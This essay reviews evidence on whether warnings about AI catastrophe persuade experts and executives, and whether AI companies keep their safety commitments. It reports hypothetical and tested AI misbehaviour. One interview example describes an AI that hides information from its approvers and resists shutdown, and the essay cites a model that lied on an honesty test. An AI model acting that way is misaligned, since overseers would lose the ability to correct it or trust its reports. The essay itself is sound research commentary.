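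The randomized reading experiment in the same survey avoids this problem. The three warnings were by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy, who wrote about dangerous technologies in general; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described a vivid scenario set in the near future. The comparison text, a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, didn't mention extinction. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

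Concern rose slightly, but Field could not distinguish the change from chance, and readers of the warnings responded much like readers of the *Wired* article. One participant complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 per text if they divided evenly, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes of reading is also much weaker exposure than an hour with a speaker. The result is modest evidence against the idea that a good article would persuade experts.

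### Six months after a conversation

Neither study followed people for more than a day, so neither shows whether a change of mind lasts. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, collected the best evidence on this. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen at random from submissions to two major machine-learning conferences, for 40 to 60 minutes each.

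The invitation mentioned the benefits and risks of AI but not AI safety, so these researchers, unlike the Harvard audience, hadn't volunteered to hear about catastrophe. They still weren't representative. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of the people invited responded, which favored sociable people with time to talk, or those who wanted the payment.

Gates presented two arguments in the interviews. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Gates illustrated the second argument with an AI that runs a company and needs human approval for its plans. After people have stopped several plans, the AI starts leaving information out of the one-page memo it sends for approval. For each argument, 55 of the researchers said at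 some point that it was valid, though some of them also raised objections.

On July 29, 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new actions in their work.

This is the closest known measure of how often technical people who hear the arguments come to believe them, and how often those who believe them act. Even if all 12 who acted were among the 42 whose beliefs changed, fewer than a third of the 42 did anything new. Acting on a worry is also much easier for a researcher than for an executive, because a researcher can start a side project without giving up a product launch or persuading a board.

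Gates did not ask which way the researchers' beliefs had changed, so the 51% can't be read as the share who became more worried. Those who had accepted the first argument were less likely to report a lasting effect than those who hadn't. Of the 19 who said during the interview that they hadn't changed their minds, 7 later reported a lasting effect. Some may have come away with a clearer idea of what safety researchers think, or of why they themselves disagreed.

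"New actions" is just as vague and could mean anything from reading a paper to changing fields. The researchers were also replying to someone who had spent an hour with them, which may have encouraged generous answers. The study had no comparison group that had talked to Gates about something else.

People's stated intentions were a poor guide to what they did. During the interviews, 13 researchers said they might be interested in working on the long-term safety of AI, but almost all wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. None of the 11 who answered the follow-up reported a new action. All 12 people who did act had either said no to such work or given no answer about it. The numbers are too small to show that interest makes action less likely, but they are a reason to be careful with an executive who expresses interest in AI safety without a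 particular decision in mind.

### When informed people argue for months

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with very good records of predicting world events, to forecast threats to humanity from AI and other sources. An hour may not be enough for a complicated argument, but these participants had four months. The organizers rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that helped others forecast better, so everyone had a reason to make their best case.

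Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

One objection was that many participants were new to the arguments and had dozens of other questions to answer. The institute therefore ran a second project in April and May 2023 that dealt only with AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks debating 11 people who were worried about AI. The skeptics read a long series of essays, and most attended question sessions with experts, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone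 from the other side, and the organizers asked both people to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

By the end of the project, the median skeptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median estimate in the concerned group had fallen from 25% to 20%. The project defined such a catastrophe strictly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. But the groups were also far apart on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, which the skeptics gave a 1% chance and the concerned group 32%.

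Even this slight convergence had little to do with persuasion. The skeptics' median estimate rose, but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take the danger seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and the news seems to have influenced them at least as much as the skeptics did.

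Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate. Rosenberg and colleagues found a more basic disagreement about what counts as good evidence. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments that depend on several steps of logic. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight. They also started from a different precedent, that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

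These skeptics were probably harder to persuade than most people. The institute selected them from the 2022 tournament, where they had already been through months of argument, because they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Selection at Harvard had the opposite effect, because it filled the room with people who were open to the speaker's case.

Scholars in other fields seem to change their minds more often when they work with an intellectual opponent. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of those surveyed reported updated beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. But these scholars could run studies together and see whose prediction came true, which nobody can do with a forecast about human extinction by 2100.

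Karger and colleagues think this lack of feedback makes people more inclined to look for evidence that confirms their existing beliefs, because they run little risk of being embarrassingly wrong. In the tournament, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Executives face the same temptation, since they can dismiss or endorse a warning about 2100 knowing that nobody can check it during their careers.

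### What would move a skeptic

The skeptics in the second project said that real-world demonstrations of the dangers the theory predicts would change their minds. One of the most useful questions the two groups found was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Either answer would narrow the disagreement, by worrying the skeptics or reassuring the others. But Rosenberg and colleagues weighted both outcomes by their likelihood and expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

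Amodei's call for a slowdown fits this preference for demonstrations, since he attributed it to events and not to any new argument. The incident with OpenAI's agents is the kind of event the skeptics said they were waiting for. But the skeptics made their forecasts in 2023, and it isn't known whether any of them have changed their minds since.

Some of the skeptics had probably been too slow to update. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* later checked the 2022 predictions and found that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts had expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that level in 2025. These errors don't show that the forecasters were wrong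 about extinction, but they do mean that a calm response to the arguments isn't necessarily a sign of good judgment.

For both groups, it was also highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk over time. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because when someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind, they have probably learned something important. If executives think the same way, a respected competitor who suddenly became worried might influence them more than another essay by a researcher.

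Warnings may also prompt action without persuading anyone that catastrophe is likely. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another argued that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance. People who disagree widely about the probability can still agree that something should be done, so an executive's estimate may poorly predict what the executive does.

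These arguments are probably most likely to move executives at companies that use AI but don't develop it. Many of them think of AI risk as hackers and lawsuits, so they are closer to the Harvard newcomers than to the experts. One good talk might raise their estimates by around ten percentage points, though they would be less willing listeners than the newcomers, and there is no good evidence on whether the change would last. Hearing the arguments again would probably do much less to change the minds of the people who run frontier developers.

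## Do leaders act differently once they are persuaded?

An hour with a good speaker can raise people's estimates of the danger from AI, but no known study has tracked what executives did afterward. Researchers have done this with leaders in other fields. They gave mayors, company managers, civil servants and judges new information or training, then looked at their decisions, in some cases years later. None of these experiments concerned AI or anything as serious as human survival, but they do test whether a new belief leads to a new decision.

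### Information that leaders could use at once

In late 2016, Brazilian mayors about to begin a term gathered in Brasília for a training convention. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors there to invite to an optional 45-minute session on a way to collect more tax. A presenter described studies in which simple reminder letters had led more people to pay on time. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent such reminders.

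About 32% of the municipalities in the uninvited group sent letters. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points. Since only 38% of the invited mayors came, every 100 invitations led roughly four more municipalities to send letters. The 10-point estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with an effect of anywhere from about zero to 21 points. It also relies on what officials said over the phone, although tax staff, who had less reason to flatter the mayor, gave much the same answers as the mayors.

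The session seems to have worked partly by changing beliefs. More than a year later, mayors who had attended and their tax officials gave more accurate estimates of how well the letters work. But Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that some mayors simply learned that reminder letters existed, or that a recommendation without research behind it would have worked as well. In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, about a quarter did not change their beliefs after learning the result of a study.

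The closest evidence on business leaders comes from *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele, 2020), which used an Italian survey that repeatedly gave a random subset of companies information about recent inflation. Companies that came to expect higher inflation raised their prices, sought more credit, and cut jobs and capital investment. When the central bank's interest rates were already about as low as they could go, companies with the same belief raised prices even more but no longer cut jobs. So how managers act on a belief also depends on their circumstances.

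*Inflation Expectations and Corporate Borrowing Decisions*, a follow-up by Ropele, Gorodnichenko and Coibion, matched the survey to detailed credit data. It found that companies expecting higher inflation did not change their overall demand for loans, though they did change the mix of their borrowing. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result on credit, and is a reason to prefer records of what companies did, where such records exist.

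### Training that changed later decisions

In both cases the leaders stood to gain from acting on what they learned. Two studies of longer training are more interesting because the people who changed their decisions had little to gain.

Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, studied about 200 new recruits to the upper ranks of Pakistan's civil service, whom the paper calls deputy ministers. A lottery gave some a textbook on how to tell whether a policy causes an outcome, and the rest a self-help book. Everyone wrote two essays about their book, watched a lecture by its author and joined a discussion. Six months after the lottery, the recruits had to choose between funding school computer labs and treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms. The researchers recommended the computer labs, so that nobody would choose deworming just to please them. They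 then showed everyone a summary of a 20-year randomized trial in which deworming had raised children's later earnings by 13%.

After recruits with the econometrics training saw a summary of the evidence on deworming, the share of them choosing it rose from 40% to 80%. Only those who had underestimated its benefits changed their choice, as one would expect if the evidence persuaded them. Recruits who had read the self-help book saw the same summary but were no more likely to choose deworming afterward.

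That choice was an exercise, but the researchers later looked at the officials' real budget requests. Mehmood and colleagues report in slides from January 2023 that, a year after the training, officials trained in econometrics were twice as likely to recommend money for deworming, and recommended three times as much. The training had no effect on requests for policies without trial evidence, such as renovating schools.

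This is the strongest result among these experiments, but there are reasons for caution. The workshop counted toward the recruits' graduation, which helped determine their postings, so they had a career reason to take it seriously and perhaps to keep showing that they had learned from it. Researchers often register a trial before they know its results, so that they can't later choose the most flattering outcome to report. The same team, listed as Chen and colleagues, registered this trial in December 2022, but Mehmood (2022) had already announced the one-year results in an abstract for a conference that June. By January 2023 the team had collected data for a second trial, with 230 tax officers, but had not yet analyzed it.

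The other study, *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024), examines how American federal judges' decisions changed after they took a two-week economics course. Nearly half of federal judges took the course between 1976 and 1998. It was run by the Law and Economics Center, an academic institute with funding from business and conservative foundations. Judges weren't assigned to the course at random, so the researchers compared each judge with colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. For roughly the first decade, the course had more applicants than places and admitted people in the order they applied, so the year a judge attended was partly luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so judges who had taken the course heard much the same kinds of cases as those who hadn't.

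After the course, appeals judges used more economic language in their opinions and voted against federal labor and environmental agencies about 16 percentage points more often. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was about 8 points for crimes unrelated to drugs, but for drug crimes it was about half that and too small to distinguish from zero. Milton Friedman, one of the lecturers, used to open with the case for legalizing recreational drugs. The smaller increase for drug crimes suggests that judges absorbed the content of the course rather than just becoming harsher after two weeks in conservative company.

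The result on regulation is less certain than the one on sentencing. In the main analysis, the judges' votes were already drifting in the three years before they took the course, so some of them may have signed up because their views were changing. The drift goes away when the researchers account for how many of a judge's colleagues had taken the course. However, the effect on votes also goes away when they stop giving each judge equal weight in each year. The comparison also can't show how long the effects lasted, because the judges who hadn't yet taken the course eventually did.

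### Good evidence, little change

Cities in one study usually did not adopt ideas they had tested themselves, though leaders who test an idea and see that it works should be the most responsive if persuasion is all that matters. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up with 30 American cities whose departments had run 73 randomized trials of nudges, which are small changes to the wording or design of government messages to residents. The cities had chosen to run the trials, had help from specialists, and already had the results, but they adopted the nudge in only about 20 of the 73 cases (27%).

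The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a nudge. Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, notes that cities in the study adopted 25% of the nudges that had appeared to make things worse. The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent or had created a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so the cost of new letters is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They attribute the pattern to organizational inertia. A department that sends the same letter every year will probably reuse the latest version, whereas someone has to remember a new letter and schedule it. Researchers and practitioners who tried to predict the results expected evidence to matter more than it did.

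Ethics codes are closer to warnings about AI, because they ask people to put the public's interests ahead of convenience. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) asked 63 students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 difficult situations at work. About half of them first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computing. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly for any of the 11 situations.

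One of the situations resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected official tests and reduced a car's pollution only during them. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't seen it.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. With about 50 professionals in each group, the study could have missed a difference of 15 percentage points, which is larger than the 10-point effect on the Brazilian mayors. It also measured what people said they would do, and few of them held leadership positions. McNamara and colleagues cite earlier studies in other professions, several of which found that codes reduce unethical choices.

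The same study produced a more encouraging result by accident. None of the 19 students who recognized the Volkswagen story said they would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may just be more scrupulous. But the result is consistent with skeptics of AI risk saying that a real demonstration of the danger, rather than another argument, would change their minds.

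### Four features that might explain the difference

The table compares the cases on four features that might determine whether a persuaded leader acts. The entries for these features are judgments because the studies didn't measure most of them.

| Who decided | Cost of acting | Who gains | How soon the result shows | Could they act alone? | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazilian mayors | Low | Their own municipality | Within a tax year or so | Largely | Use of reminder letters rose by 10 points |
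| Italian companies | Moderate | The company | Within months | Yes | Prices rose; jobs and capital fell |
| Pakistani officials | Public money, not their own | Schoolchildren | After up to 20 years | No, they made recommendations | Recommendations for deworming doubled |
| US judges | Almost none to the judge | Society, if the theory is right | Perhaps never | Trial judges could; appeals judges sat in threes | More votes against regulators, more prison sentences |
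| US city departments | Low | The city and its residents | Already known | Not always | 27% adoption, whatever the evidence |
| Software developers | None, as the choices were hypothetical | Customers and the public | Never | In theory | No detectable change |

Six cases can't show which of the four features matters most, especially as the studies also differed in method and in how much effort went into persuasion. But they do rule out some simple theories. A quick, visible result isn't enough to produce action, since the cities had their results and mostly didn't act on them. It isn't necessary either, because the Pakistani officials recommended spending on a benefit that would take decades to arrive. Self-interest also isn't necessary, since neither the officials nor the judges personally gained much from the decisions they changed.

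Another experiment by the same team in Pakistan tested more directly whether leaders act for other people's benefit. In *Altruism in governance* (2024), Mehmood, Naseer and Chen randomly assigned junior ministers to training in the usefulness of empathy. The trained ministers visited orphanages and volunteered in poor schools more often. Their blood donations also doubled, but only when a blood bank asked for their exact blood type. A person with the right blood type can see that their donation matters, but the head of an AI company may doubt that holding back a model would, since a competitor could release a similar one anyway.

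The successful cases are most alike in how little the leaders had to give up to act on what they were told. Reminder letters are cheap. The officials were recommending spending public money, not their own, and a federal judge with a job for life loses nothing by ruling against a regulator. The Italian companies did cut jobs and investment, but presumably to protect their profits. Hjort and colleagues warn that leaders who change their beliefs may not change policy so readily when the policy is expensive, technically demanding or politically sensitive.

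### What to expect from a warning about AI

A warning of AI catastrophe fares worse on all four features. Delaying a model could cost a frontier developer a great deal of revenue, would mostly benefit outsiders, and would not stop its rivals. By the time the warning proved correct, it could be too late to act on it.

The timing problem is also different in kind from the one in Pakistan. The benefits of deworming take 20 years to appear, but researchers had already waited that long and could show officials the result. Nobody can run a comparable trial to test whether an AI system would cause a catastrophe. The econometrics training might make an executive harder to persuade, because it taught people to demand a particular kind of proof. The trained officials offered much more than the others for randomized trials, but only about half as much for studies that showed only a correlation. An executive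 with the same standards could reasonably reply that the case for AI catastrophe rests on theory and a handful of incidents.

So the experiments suggest that warnings will change few expensive decisions. Even when the policy was a cheap letter that brought in tax revenue, inviting leaders to hear the evidence changed policy in only about four out of 100 municipalities. An invitation to a talk about AI catastrophe would probably not lead a larger share of executives to delay an important product.

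If persuasion works on companies as it did on cities and mayors, its first effects should be extra tests and safeguards within existing procedures. A developer that already reviews every model before release can add a test for dangerous abilities to that review, much as a city can reword a letter it was already going to send. Creating a committee with the power to stop a release is a bigger change, more like introducing a new letter, and it would also take power away from someone. The cities' experience also suggests that once a test is part of the routine, a company may keep it whether or not it detects anything useful.

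This prediction could be too pessimistic, because nothing in these experiments put the leaders' own lives at risk. But a danger so large and unfamiliar may feel less real than a missed sales target, and the experiments don't show which is more likely.

### Could longer training do more?

The most serious objection to this pessimism is that the judges changed their decisions on matters of principle, such as whether the state should regulate employers and whether prison deters crime, rather than on minor choices like whether to send a letter. Judges usually hold firm views on these questions, and the law and their political loyalties limit what they can do. If two weeks of teaching could shift their rulings, the reason executives haven't responded to warnings about AI may be that they have heard only short talks and open letters.

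Ash and colleagues suggest that the course was so persuasive because it taught economics as a general way of thinking and didn't tell judges how to rule in particular cases, which they would have recognized as lobbying. The teachers were also prominent economists with reputations to protect. They included liberals as well as conservatives, though one regular instructor recalled that the organizers kept the liberals to safe topics. Judges of both parties praised the course, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a liberal Supreme Court justice, who wrote that the instruction was "far more intense than the Florida sun."

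Warnings about AI rarely reach executives through a course like the one the judges took. They usually come with a demand, such as a pause or a new law, and often from people whom executives see as campaigners or competitors. A course that taught executives how AI systems learn, how they fail and how to test them, then let executives draw their own conclusions, might have more influence than another open letter, but its effects would be less predictable. Judges gave harsher sentences after their course, even though it did not emphasize criminal law. An economist could have guessed that it would make them more lenient, since prisons are expensive and prisoners don't work.

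The evidence that trusted peers spread the change is weaker. In a 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues reported that judges who sat with course graduates began to use more economic language themselves. In the later version, they find little evidence of such spillovers. The Brazilian study is somewhat more promising, because tax officials' beliefs became more accurate although the mayors, not the officials, had attended the session. But those officials worked for the mayors, who had gone home with a written summary to pass on. An executive is less likely to take instruction from the head of a rival company.

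The judges also benefited from attending the course. The Law and Economics Center paid for them to stay at a beachside hotel with their families, and afterward sent them reading material and invitations to further events. Trial judges appointed by Republican presidents became more likely to be promoted to a higher court after attending. These benefits may explain part of the effect, and an executive who adopted a stricter view of AI risk could not count on similar ones.

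Job security is probably the most important difference between judges and executives. Federal judges serve for life, and their cases don't move to another court if they become stricter, so they are free to rule according to a new belief. A chief executive who held back a profitable model would have to answer to investors, employees and customers, some of whom would leave. The judges are therefore good evidence that long training can change what powerful people want to do, but weaker evidence that executives could act on such a change.

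The history of the course suggests an experiment. If a course on AI risk for executives had more applicants than places, the organizers could choose by lottery who attends this year and who waits until next year. Researchers could then compare what the two groups' companies bought, released or delayed in the meantime. There are too few frontier developers for this, but the study could include companies that use AI, and their purchasing records would be more reliable than another survey.

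## Do companies carry out their AI ethics and safety statements?

A chief executive who becomes worried about AI can sign a public statement quickly, spending almost no company money. If leaders mostly act on new beliefs when doing so takes little effort or money, signatures should be among the first results of a warning that persuades them. AI companies have signed many promises since 2023, and researchers have begun to check whether the companies keep them.

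### Earlier promises and what became of them

Companies published AI principles long before most executives talked about extinction. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 sets of AI ethics principles or guidelines from companies, governments and research bodies. Many endorsed values that few people oppose. Critics suspected companies of publishing principles to look responsible and head off regulation, and called this "ethics washing", by analogy with greenwashing.

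Google's principles of June 2018 were more specific than most. After employees protested about its work analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to design AI for weapons and decided not to renew the contract. Giving up the contract was costly, but Google removed the promise in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

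The best evidence on whether companies act on the statements their executives sign comes from outside AI. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies. They committed to serving customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Like most AI pledges, the statement was broad and unenforceable.

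Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School asked companies that had signed the statement who had approved the decision. Of the 48 that replied, only one said its board of directors had approved it. Chief executives normally take major changes of strategy to the board, so most of those who signed probably didn't think they were making one. When shareholders later proposed that companies put the statement into effect, most companies replied that signing it hadn't required them to change anything.

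The accounting scholars Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal found that the signatories had violated environmental and labor laws more often than other companies in the same industries. This doesn't show that signing made them worse, since a company with a poor record has more reason to want good publicity. But anyone who relied on the signature to find better-behaved companies would have done worse than by picking at random.

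A signatory could reply that it already treated its workers and customers well, so it had nothing to change. That may be true of some companies, but then the statement described their behavior without changing it. AI companies can say the same about safety.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The most systematic check on AI promises covers eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed that July, and eight more signed in September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

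Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments, in their original wording, into 30 yes-or-no questions, for a total of 480 scores. A company got one point for each question if its own published documents showed it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. Two of them scored every question independently and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team discussed the remaining cases until it agreed.

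| Commitment | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Publish what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society and empower safety teams | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models for dangerous abilities, with outside help ("red-teaming") | 35% |
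| Use AI on major problems such as disease, and educate the public | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The average score was 53%, but the abstract Wang and colleagues published with the conference proceedings gives 52%. The detailed scores total 256 of 480 points, or 53.3%. The text of the paper lists slightly lower totals for Palantir and Scale AI, which would lower the average to 52.5%.

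The paper's two figures for model weights also differ because of Palantir's score. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief would need them to run a copy. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies on zero, and the paper names Palantir as one of the 11. The detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies on zero. On either count, most signatories had published nothing to show that they were keeping this promise.

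For catastrophic risk, a few individual questions matter more than the averages. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the dangers the commitments list, including cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and help with biological weapons. They were also the only companies to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues note the market rewards anyway.

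Some of the points were too easy to earn. Companies that don't make audio or images got full marks for labeling them. Without the four questions on labeling, the overall average would fall to about 47%. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions undermined those steps. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

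### What a zero means

A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose how scores zero, the same as a company that leaves them unprotected. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence. They also have a good reason to keep security details secret, since describing how a company watches for disloyal employees would help those employees. The 17% therefore measures how much companies have disclosed about protecting their weights, and their actual protection could be much better than that figure suggests.

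Wang and colleagues don't think the need for secrecy justifies all of the companies' silence. For each question about model weights, at least one company disclosed enough to satisfy it, so companies can share useful information without revealing much sensitive detail. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had a program for detecting insider threats without explaining how to evade it.

A score of zero is better evidence that a company hasn't kept its promise for some promises than for others. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who find flaws. They probably hadn't kept that promise, because such a reward only works if outsiders know about it. A program for catching spies, however, can work in secret. A zero for protecting model weights is also weak evidence for some companies, because the White House asked for this protection even from those that mostly used models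 built by others, which may have had few weights to protect.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that signing had changed a company's behavior, because Wang and colleagues had no scores from before 2023 and no comparison group of companies that hadn't signed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fit the commitments better. To help separate the effects of prior caution from those of signing, they recommend that companies report what they did differently because they had signed.

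### From Seoul to frontier safety policies

The promises that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 more closely matched the warnings of catastrophe. Each signatory agreed to decide in advance which risks from its models would be intolerable, test for them, and publish a safety framework explaining how. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below their own limits. Depending on the timing, keeping this promise could cost a company a great deal of money.

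Publishing the framework is the easiest part to check. Of the 20 companies that signed, 16 at first and four later, 12 had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the other eight as having published nothing, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarized its existing AI rules, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

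The pledge probably produced some of these documents. Its signatories agreed to publish them by the next summit, in February 2025, and the number of companies with one more than doubled during 2025, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). But Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023, before the pledge, and upcoming laws in Europe and California may also have encouraged companies to publish.

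Most of the policies set thresholds, levels of ability at which a danger becomes serious, and call for extra safeguards when a model reaches one. OpenAI's policy has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches the High level for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. At the Critical level, a model could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards while it is still developing the model.

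All 12 policies include safeguards for released models, and 11 cover the security of model weights. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. The policies differ more than these counts suggest. METR notes that Cohere and Nvidia emphasize risks in particular fields of use rather than catastrophe, and the threats in Cohere's policy include malware and illegal discrimination.

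The counts also go out of date quickly because companies can rewrite their policies at any time. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic has issued five more versions since. The first, in February 2026, dropped its commitment to pause.

### Do companies follow their own policies?

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks cases in which AI companies appear to break or bend their safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the group, describes several. In the clearest case, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The company said the limit didn't apply because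 the model was for coding.

The other cases are harder to judge. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that it classed as "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that under OpenAI's policy, that rating required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability.

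In the same month, Google released an upgrade to its Deep Think reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy calls for new evaluations when performance increases materially. When the Midas Project asked about these, a spokesperson said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. Google hadn't published those tests at launch, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had skipped the new evaluations or just not written them up.

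The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules and chose these cases because they looked like failures, so they don't show how often companies follow their policies. But the cases do show that when a policy's wording is open to dispute, the company that wants to release the model also decides what the wording means.

Executives also often make the final decision. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's internal safety advisers, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without its executives' agreement. The chief executive's opinion of the danger therefore still matters under a frontier safety policy, and it may decide what happens when a test result is borderline.

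### Grades from an advocate

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its latest index in July 2026. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and "existential safety" (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities). The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to June 3 and sent every company a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

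| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety | Signed Seoul commitments | Published a frontier safety policy | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Meta | D+ | F | Yes | Yes | Declined |
| Z.ai | D- | F | Yes | No | No public position |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | No | No | No public position |
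| xAI | F | F | Yes | Yes | Signed the safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No | No | No public position |
| Mistral | F | F | Yes | No | Signed |

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic weakened its commitments while its public warnings became sharper, according to the same index.

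Companies whose leaders accept the warnings don't always get better grades. The heads of the three top companies all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Mistral, which has consistently played down the danger, came last. But xAI got a failing grade even though Musk has been warning about AI for more than a decade. Z.ai is a more striking exception. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, is the only one of the nine companies' heads to have signed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Yet Z.ai hasn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, and the reviewers failed it on existential safety.

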